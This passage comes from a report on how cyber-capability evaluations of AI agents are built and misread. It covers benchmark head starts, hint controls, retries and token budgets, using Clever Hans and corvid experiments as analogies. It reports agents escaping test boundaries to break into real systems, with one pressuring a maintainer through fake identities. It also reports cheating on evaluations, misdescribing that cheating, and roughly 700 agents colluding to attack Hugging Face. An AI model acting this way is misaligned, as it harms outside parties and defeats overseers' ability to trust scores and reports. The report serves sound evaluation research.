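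Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares two rungs directly. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file that contained a flaw or only the flawed function, eight times each. Naming the right function is trivial when a model sees only one, so a fairer measure is how often the model also explained a key part of how the flaw works. The results for the FreeBSD flaw were as follows.

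| Model | Whole file | Flawed function only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Semgrep's summary and detailed results are inconsistent for the fifth model, DeepSeek R1. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its whole-file runs, but only after reporting a different flaw. Even the whole-file test was much easier than a real search, because Semgrep had already picked the file.

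Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. Fort's larger claim is that a good harness can narrow the search by sending cheap models through all the code and filtering out their false alarms. This is plausible, and AISLE has since described a simple pipeline that it says recovered one of Mythos's findings without being told where the relevant code was. By Fort's account, Mythos also had help from Anthropic's harness, which ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, let the model run experiments and used a crash detector to confirm its findings.

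Neither company could settle how much of the discovery was due to Mythos itself, because neither ran Mythos on its own test or ran the cheaper models in Anthropic's harness. Both also had a commercial interest in the answer. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters most, and Semgrep concluded that models do better when conventional tools first pick out the code worth examining. The experiments do show that a model's ability to recognise a flaw in isolated code is poor evidence that it can find the flaw itself.

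### How large an advance Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building attacks from known flaws.

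Many of the benchmarks in the index give the agent a head start, as five examples show.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw | Make the program crash |
| ExploitGym | A description of the flaw, with standard protections turned off | Use the flaw to run code of its own |
| ExploitBench | A description of the flaw, with standard protections turned on | Gain as many as possible of 16 kinds of control |
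| SCONE-Bench | The code of a smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain | Find a flaw and exploit it |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | No description of the flaw and no source code | Find a way to attack a web application |

A high score on the first three shows that a model can exploit a flaw once somebody has found it. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that measured how well models find flaws in source code and was still hard enough to separate the best ones, so it used evidence from real use. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may be due to more searching rather than the model being better at finding flaws.

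Results from curl, a heavily audited piece of software, point the same way. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is a weak test of Mythos, because the flaws those tools could find had already been removed and there may have been few left.

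Epoch AI thought it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice, and that its advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. This fits Fort's own results, in which most of the small models recognised the flaw but could not tell when it had been fixed.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

Evaluators can build a ladder only if they know what access the agent has on each rung, and several incidents in 2026 showed that they sometimes don't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Mobile Europe, OpenAI also reported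 that one of its agents had hacked an AI startup during testing.

AISI made a different mistake. According to its *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not expect them to use it against real people. It ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

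The incident also affects how to read the scores. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so they had resources that no evaluator had provided, and their runs were no longer independent of the earlier ones. Open internet access may also let an agent look up an answer instead of working it out.

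AISI learned of this when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and requires staff to justify internet access each time. Thesis9 reports that it kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy runs.

Evaluators can also study what an agent would do with access before granting it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire test environment, so none of the agent's actions reached a real system. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

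Checking a range's boundaries beforehand can miss an unintended route. A script could try to contact every machine that should be out of reach, but on Zero Energy an ordinary attempt would probably have failed, as the designers intended, because the router let through only connections disguised as internal ones. Evaluators therefore also need to use the record of each run to trace how the agent first reached each machine, and compare that route with the access they meant to give it.

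## Cues, leaked answers and remembered solutions

A run record can show how an agent reached a machine but not why it chose that one. The model may have worked out where to go, or got the answer from a hint, a leaked file or a solution in its training text. Psychologists faced a similar problem in 1904 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he appeared to add, read and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed these abilities were real, and an earlier inquiry had ruled out deliberate tricks. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst reports the experiments that explained the performance. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer.

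| Test | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Picking out written words | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so nobody could blame the failures on a tired or distracted horse.

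Hans evidently depended on the questioner, and Pfungst next tested whether Hans needed to see him. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 6% of 35 trials when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst then deliberately gave the cue at the wrong time. He asked for 13 taps but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. Blocking the cue had shown that Hans needed it, and this test showed that the cue could produce an answer without any arithmetic.

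The first blinders were too small and nearly spoiled the investigation. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them, and he answered 72% of those trials correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have found that Hans was right in about half of all such trials, and might have concluded that he did not need to see anyone.

Blinding means keeping information from people who could influence a result. In Pfungst's first experiment, the questioner was blind to the answer. Many modern trials are double-blind, meaning neither the subjects nor the experimenters who deal with them know who is in which condition.

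### Cues in an agent's environment

An evaluator who builds a cyber task knows the solution and may unintentionally give cues to it, as von Osten did. The freight company range contained several such cues, and a harder version could contain more.

| Source of the answer | Example in the freight range | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A hint in the instructions | The engineer's line advising against the mail server | Someone who does not know the solution writes the instructions |
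| A suggestive name | "payroll-backup" | Neutral names, or names swapped between machines |
| A tool name that reveals the method | A tool called "reuse saved password" | A neutral name, with a plain description of what the tool accepts and returns |
| A solution on the web | A blog post by someone who solved the range | Blocked web access |
| An answer readable outside the intended path | A copy of the payroll file in the evaluator's setup folder | Decoy files or flags in such places |
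| A success check that accepts the wrong thing | A check that accepts any file named "payroll" | The same range with the flaw patched |

An evaluator can measure the effect of a hint by alternating two conditions, as Pfungst did. Half of the runs would use instructions from someone who knows the route, and half from someone who knows only the goal, the rules and the agent's starting access. The people who judge the run records also need to be blinded, because a reviewer who knows that a run came from a famous model may see a clever deduction where another reviewer would see a guess.

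A decoy flag is a false answer in the correct format, placed where an agent will find it only by leaving the intended path. If the agent submits it, the evaluator knows where the agent looked. An agent may also find the decoy and recognise it as bait, so not submitting it does not prove that the agent stayed on the path. It also helps to generate a new, unpredictable flag for every run, so that a flag copied from the web will not work, although the agent could still get the method from a published walkthrough.

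Patching the flaw is the broadest control because the evaluator doesn't have to guess where the leak is. The intended solution no longer works, so an agent that still "succeeds" has found a leaked answer, a faulty check or a second flaw that the designers overlooked. The evaluator can tell which only from the run record, and finding a second flaw would be a real achievement.

An evaluator cannot correct the original success rate simply by subtracting the success rate on the patched version. Suppose an agent passes 60% of runs on the original range and 15% on the patched one. It may look for shortcuts only after legitimate attempts fail, in which case few of its successes on the original range were false.

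Researchers have built such tests. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published a study of cheating in its own evaluations. The *Background* to the study describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built, on which some leading models cheated in most cases. It also reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that tests models, blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks.

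### Counting hints

Evaluators can also give hints on purpose and measure how many an agent needs. Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges from past competitions, has a guided mode that leads the agent through each challenge with a series of smaller questions. In its developers' 2024 results, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges without guidance and 17.5% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% without guidance and 15% with it. With guidance, GPT-4o solved two more challenges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one fewer, differences too small to show much about whether the guidance helped. Because scores can differ between modes, each one needs a label stating which mode produced it.

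In 2024, Google DeepMind proposed counting an expert's help in bits, the unit of information theory. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. If an expert steers an agent by picking one of eight suggested actions at each of five steps, the help amounts to

5 × log₂ 8 = 15 bits.

An agent that picked at random among the same suggestions would match all five choices about once in 2¹⁵ (32,768) runs. Its real chance of success could be much higher, because several suggestions might work at any step and an agent can recover from a poor choice. A later analysis of DeepMind's approach found that estimates based on expert choices understated how often agents succeeded unaided.

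The number of bits also does not measure how hard the information was to obtain. Pointing the freight agent to one of the five other machines supplies about 2.3 bits, but could save it an hour of searching. Evaluators therefore need to report what each hint contained and at which stage they gave it, as well as the total number of bits.

### How often agents cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is meant as a shortcut and either falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The researchers used a language model to search the records of cyber tests for such actions. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to.

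The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Common methods were searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI suggests that training methods matter as well as capability.

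These figures are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. But they count attempts rather than successes, so a 14% rate does not mean that 14% of the successes were false. AISI says that its staff read the run records by hand before publishing capability results and that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated a published score.

Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable than reading the record of what it did. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

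CAISI uses a different definition, based on what the evaluator intended the test to measure. If an agent looks up a walkthrough when nobody has forbidden it, the agent breaks no rule, but its success is no longer evidence of hacking skill. If an agent attacks the evaluation software and fails, it breaks a rule, but its score is unaffected. AISI's definition is better for judging an agent's conduct, and CAISI's is better for judging a score.

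By that standard, CAISI found several false successes in its older evaluation records:

- GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges with the help of online solutions three times, and o3 did so once. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a flag that someone had left in a configuration file.
- On a private version of CVE-Bench, several models achieved the required effect without using the intended flaw. In one task, the agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but GPT-4o overloaded the server with data instead.
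- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 consulted a later version of the code, which already contained the repair, in 2 of 498 tasks. In 5 tasks, o4-mini wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing flags on Cybench, and all of them tried it at least once, but no guess worked. Successful cheating is rare on most of these benchmarks, so spot checks can easily miss it, and CAISI recommends using AI tools to search all the records.

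### How much cheating changes a score

Rare cheating has little effect on an average over 498 tasks, but it matters much more when it is concentrated in the few long tasks that determine a result. This happened when METR, an independent evaluator, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% success. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and that METR considered none of these figures robust.

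Counting the attempts as either failures or successes means guessing whether the model could have done the work without the loophole. Leaving them out discards much of the evidence about long tasks. To find out what the model can do, an evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a way to calculate the damage. They audited 2,385 run records from 15 agent benchmarks and required evidence of three things before calling a score misleading: the test exposed a shortcut, the agent's result depended on it (or the grader itself was faulty), and the grader gave credit. An agent that reads a hidden answer file but does not use it in its submission would not count. Where a fair comparison exists, they define the inflation as

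G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

On AutoLab, one of the 15 benchmarks, 24 of 36 records (67%) met the standard. In one task, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known design was already public, and the agent received full marks for submitting it, with no sign of having searched for one itself. In other AutoLab runs, agents exploited hidden files, patterns in how the tasks had been generated, or weaknesses in the scoring.

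The audit measured G in five cases, with values from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. In the most extreme case, an empty submission received full credit. None of the five cases came from AutoLab, so the audit does not show how far AutoLab's scores would fall without the shortcuts. The 15 benchmarks also include no dedicated test of offensive cyber skill.

Shao and colleagues used a language model to judge the records. They checked its judgments against human labels on 53 runs from another benchmark, Frontier Science. Of the 31 runs it flagged, 29 were real cases of copying, but it missed 9 other cases. If the judge is similarly accurate on AutoLab, the AutoLab figure may be somewhat too low.

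### Remembered solutions

A model can still recall solutions from its training data when web access is blocked. Many CTF challenges have published walkthroughs, and a model trained on one may repeat the steps or even the flag. The record would then look like an unusually efficient solution, with few wrong turns and little exploration.

Human specialists recognise familiar kinds of flaw, and a model that learned a technique from a walkthrough and can use it on a new system likewise has a real and possibly dangerous skill. The control has to distinguish that model from one that can only repeat the walkthrough. As with the trap tubes, this means changing the task's surface details and its underlying principle separately.

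| Version of the challenge | Names, story and layout | Flaw | Agent that only repeats the walkthrough | Agent that can apply the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Disguised | New | Original | Usually fails | Succeeds |
| Near copy | Original | Replaced by a different one | Tries the old attack and fails | Notices that the old attack no longer fits, and may find the new flaw |

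The near copy is especially informative because an agent that remembers the solution should make different mistakes from one that works it out. An agent that keeps trying the old attack after clear evidence that the flaw is gone is probably following a remembered solution, but one that drops that attack and studies the new code is not, even if it runs out of time.

A lower score on a disguised version can have other causes. Longer names or a more complicated layout may make the challenge harder even for people who have never seen the original. Evaluators can check this by giving both versions to specialists who do not know the challenge, or to a model trained before anyone published a solution.

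An experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how much a surface pattern can raise a score. The task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The researchers built this case to test their audit, so it doesn't show how often such effects occur. An evaluator could have exposed the trick by shuffling the variables, without reading the code.

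Frontier Science, which draws on published research, offers less controlled evidence from ordinary runs. Agents whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the rest averaged 0.403. This gap of 0.447 is the smallest of the five in the audit. Because the agents themselves determined which runs relied on the paper, some of the gap may come from how thoroughly they worked in general.

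The same problem affected simpler tests before agents became common. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from features such as single words and pairs of words. The classifiers could not reason about the questions, but they predicted the answers well above chance on several benchmarks. Some language models also did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. The researchers considered this suggestive but not conclusive, because the pattern did not hold for every model and benchmark.

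### Breaking out of the test

Cheating on a task may take more skill than doing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, which asks agents to exploit flaws described to them. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access, but agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used to supply them with program packages. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

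OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to get the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, instead report that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their tasks were impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. These agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

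As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received credit for an exploit that was impossible in that environment. The impossible tasks were an accidental version of the patched-environment control. They show the control's main danger, which is that an agent has more reason to cheat when it cannot succeed honestly. Evaluators who use patched tasks therefore need especially secure boundaries.

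These tasks should count as failures in the ExploitGym score, but recording only the failures would leave out the most important evidence from the runs. OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new routes into real systems without seeing the systems' source code. The incident supports this well, because Hugging Face's network was not built as a test and nobody had planted a route through it. An evaluator should therefore record the break-in as a separate finding and describe what the agents did and what help they had.

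The agents had a lot of help, much of it from each other. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. They also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies to public models.

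The incident is therefore evidence about a large group of agents that could share discoveries, and it does not show how often one agent would succeed. Nobody can rerun it against Hugging Face, but an evaluator could build a similar, sealed network and compare single agents with groups, with and without a message board and exposed credentials. Each agent's task would be to break in, so an intrusion would count as success rather than as cheating on another task.

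## Success signals, retries and compute budgets

An agent with no hints or leaked answers can still succeed without a good plan if it gets enough attempts and learns which ones worked. String-pulling experiments show how much birds can achieve through feedback alone.

### Pulling string without a clear view

Some crows and parrots can retrieve meat hanging from a perch on a long string within seconds of seeing it. They pull up a length of string, step on it and pull again. They may imagine the result before they start, or they may repeat whatever brings the meat visibly closer. Success with an ordinary string is consistent with both explanations.

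Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows*, restricted crows' view of the meat to test whether they pull the string by following a plan or by relying on visual feedback. They hung the string through a 3 cm hole in a sheet of plywood, so a crow could see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether an object is getting nearer. A crow with a plan should do almost as well as it would with a clear view, because it already knows what pulling and stepping achieve, while one that relies on feedback should do worse. The researchers tested 12 wild crows in three groups of four.

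| Group | Result with the plywood |
|---|---|
| Ten trials with an ordinary string first | All four got the meat at least twice in ten trials, but the share of pulls followed by a step fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and errors rose tenfold |
| No earlier experience | One succeeded, after gradual improvement |
| No earlier experience, but a mirror that gave a side view | Two succeeded, about as efficiently as the experienced birds |

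The experienced crows made errors in 63% of pull-and-step attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, and in 9% when they had. These results favour feedback over planning, but the groups were small. With four birds, the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625, even if every bird got worse. The plywood may also have hindered the birds in other ways. The mirror helps to rule this out because it changes only what the bird can see, though there were only two successes.

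A later experiment removed almost all the useful feedback. In *An end to insight*, Taylor, Knaebe and Gray (2012) laid the strings out horizontally, one with a visible 10 cm gap, according to the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012). Humans solved the task, but no crow showed a significant preference for the connected string.

Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021), in *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, gave a similar choice to kea, a species of parrot. The kea chose at chance, and feedback from practice with hanging strings did not improve their first choices. But after the practice, they pulled one string and then tried to switch in 28 of 120 trials, and in 27 of those they moved from the wrong string to the right one.

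Crows may still be able to plan despite these results. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) placed the stages of a task out of sight of each other, so a crow had to use one tool to fetch another while remembering what it could not see. In the later tests, a crow failed the trial if it picked up a tool and inspected an apparatus without using the tool on it. This rule stopped the birds from working out the answer as they went, and some still succeeded. An agent that relies on feedback in one cyber range may likewise be able to plan in another.

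### What repeated attempts can achieve

A harness can give an agent feedback on whether its attempts are working. It may report when a program crashes, so the agent can keep varying an input until it does. It may also accept unlimited flag submissions, or restart failed runs and record only the best one.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

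1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the agent still has to identify which attempt succeeded. If it must submit one result and picks at random, its chance of success is 5%, the same as with a single attempt.

A signal that is sometimes wrong gives a result in between. If the signal always recognises a success but also approves 5% of failures, an agent that stops at the first approved attempt will be correct about 45% of the time.

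Real attempts are not independent. A model tends to make the same mistake each time, and it cannot do some tasks however often it tries. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Making 20 attempts at each task would then still give 5%. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, putting the average into the formula for independent attempts overstates the benefit of retrying. Retrying can also help more than the formula predicts, as when an agent learns from a failure or finds notes from an earlier run. Evaluators should therefore measure success after k attempts directly.

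Failed attempts can also reduce an agent's chance of success. If defenders notice each failure with probability 0.1 and then shut the agent out, the 64% falls to about 33%. AISI's ranges have had no such penalty, so an agent could fail as often as its budget allowed.

### Signals that an attacker would also receive

Some feedback is a normal part of the task. An intruder who tries a password learns at once whether it works, so hiding this from an agent would make the test less realistic. Feedback is a concern when it exists only because someone built a test.

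| Signal | Would a real attacker receive it? |
|---|---|
| A server accepts a login | Yes |
| A program crashes on the attacker's own machine | Yes, if the attacker can get a copy of the program |
| A live server stops responding | Yes, but its owner may notice too |
| A scorer confirms that a string is the flag | No; the attacker has to recognise valuable data |
| The harness announces that the agent has completed a step of the intended route | No |
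| The run stops at the moment of success | No; the attacker has to decide when the job is done |

In the freight company range, the second kind of help came at the end, when fixed code detected the payroll file and stopped the run. A real thief would have had to tell the current file from last year's without that help.

Even a realistic success signal can reward the wrong behavior. A harness that reported only "the server is down" would have encouraged GPT-4o's overload attack in CAISI's tests.

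### Testing how much the signal contributed

The most direct control is to withhold the success signal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, did this with six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The study excluded multiple-choice questions because an agent could have tried each option in turn.

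On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with the signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The signal had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks, including TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line and can often run their own checks.

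These figures probably understate how much the signal helps, because in runs without it the scorer still gave credit if any submission was correct, even when the agent did not know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates without the signal fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

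An evaluator can close this gap by requiring the agent to declare which attempt worked before anyone tells it. Only the declared attempt counts, and the evaluator checks it against the state of the network. The check is necessary because models AISI tested did not reliably report their shortcuts when asked. The evaluator can also measure how often the agent claims a success it does not have. An attacker's agent that made such false claims would waste the attacker's time or abandon an intrusion too early.

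Limiting submissions is simpler. Reporting success after one, three and ten submissions from the same runs shows how much of the score came from resubmitting. The limit matters most when there are few possible answers. A script that tried 999 different four-digit codes would find the right one about 10% of the time. Such a script would have no realistic chance of guessing a long random flag, but unlimited submissions would still let an agent try every string it found that might be the flag.

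The last control gives a random or scripted searcher the same budget as the model, measured in either attempts or money. The choice of measure can reverse the result. A script that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 2% chance of success in 20 attempts, far below the model's 64%. If the money spent on the model's 20 attempts could buy 5,000 scripted ones, the script's chance would be over 99%. Matching the number of attempts shows whether the model chooses better than the script. To find out whether an attacker would need the model at all, the comparison has to match the money spent.

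Nobody has yet published all of these controls for a major cyber evaluation. The cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed always included the success signal, so they don't show how much it helped.

### What larger budgets changed

Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can work by capping its turns, cost or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Until late 2025 these limits seemed to matter little, because most models got stuck well before reaching them.

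AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports a joint study with Irregular that tested this assumption. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Larger budgets raised success rates for older and newer models, but the newer ones kept improving for longer and could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

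Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would therefore take another 50 million tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

Irregular proposes judging such results by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds once in 20 runs costs $200 per success. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra money only prolongs runs that will fail.

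In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that the token budget also affects estimates of progress. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80%-success time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

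Even a limit of 50 million tokens may be too low. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's 71 CTFs were still improving at that limit. Many published scores cannot be compared on this basis. Of 61 sources they checked, covering cyber and other benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 46% did not say how many submissions each run allowed.

### Whether the gains belong to the model

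McFadyen and colleagues compare a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. On this view, the model does the extra work when given a larger budget, and a low limit just keeps evaluators from seeing what it can do. AISI's comparison supports this, since newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token, which a generous budget alone would not explain.

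Attackers can also afford long runs. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a range test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators who stopped a safety test at 2 million tokens would be assuming that attackers give up early.

The opposing view is that a score should describe the model, not the evaluator's budget. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score reported without its budget measures the budget as much as the model. It accepts high-budget results as upper limits for judging risk, but objects to comparing the best of several attempts directly with a single attempt. The harness also contributes to the results of long runs. AISI's harness had to compress the agent's history so that the model could continue past its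 input limit, and AISI acknowledges that it can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the harness.

A larger budget does not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs and calculated what each would have scored under a lower limit. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, but did not improve meaningfully on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Comparing each run with itself removes differences due to luck, but an agent that knew it had a smaller budget might have worked differently.

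Both sides can accept a curve of success at each budget, but the curve doesn't show how the agent used the extra tokens. One agent may use 50 million tokens to test and revise a theory about the network, while another may use them on hundreds of unrelated guesses until the harness reports a success. The first run is much better evidence of reasoning as defined here, because the agent's later choices depend on what it found earlier.

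Splitting the same budget across separate runs helps to tell these apart. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 41.7% with one long run and 60.6% with ten short ones, so starting afresh helped more than continuing, at least when a scorer could pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did better with one long run, though that test had only 12 problems.

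The same comparison on a cyber range would need a third condition, in which ten short runs pass their notes from one to the next. If the fresh runs, which start without notes, did as well as the long run, the agent would have gained little from building on its own discoveries. If the runs with notes matched the long run and the fresh runs did worse, the long run's advantage would come from accumulated knowledge. The evaluator could then read the notes to see whether the model had worked something out or had only ruled out failed guesses.

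## Harnesses that hide what a model can do

A harness can lower a model's score by adding difficulties unrelated to the ability under test. Animal experiments can have a similar problem. In Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi's study, only two of the five chimpanzees solved the trap tube. The task required them to push the food with a stick, so a chimpanzee that understood the trap could still have failed because it found the stick hard to manage.

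### Chimpanzees without a tool

In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) gave eight chimpanzees a version of the trap problem that needed no stick. The food and two traps were in a transparent box, and the chimpanzees could put a finger through holes in the front to slide the food left or right. The holes were too narrow for the food to come out. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the working trap, in 40 to 100 trials.

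The box differed from the earlier tubes in other ways too, so the researchers isolated the tool's effect using the new apparatus, on which chimpanzees with experience of the box had done better than beginners. About half of the seven experienced animals and half of the eight beginners had to use a tool, and they did significantly worse than those that didn't.

The result is weaker evidence about beginners. As Völter and Call (2014) point out in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, only one of the eight inexperienced animals solved the new task, and that animal did not have to use a tool. When nearly every subject fails, an experiment can't show much about what made the task harder. A cyber range that no model completes has the same limitation, because a better harness might help considerably without producing a single success.

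Völter and Call then tested 21 apes on a vertical maze with traps on several levels. Apes that had to move the food with a stick did worse than apes that used their fingers, and failed to learn to avoid the traps. But apes that had already learned to avoid the traps had no particular trouble with the stick. Völter and Call suggest that watching the stick and the traps at the same time overloads a beginner's attention.

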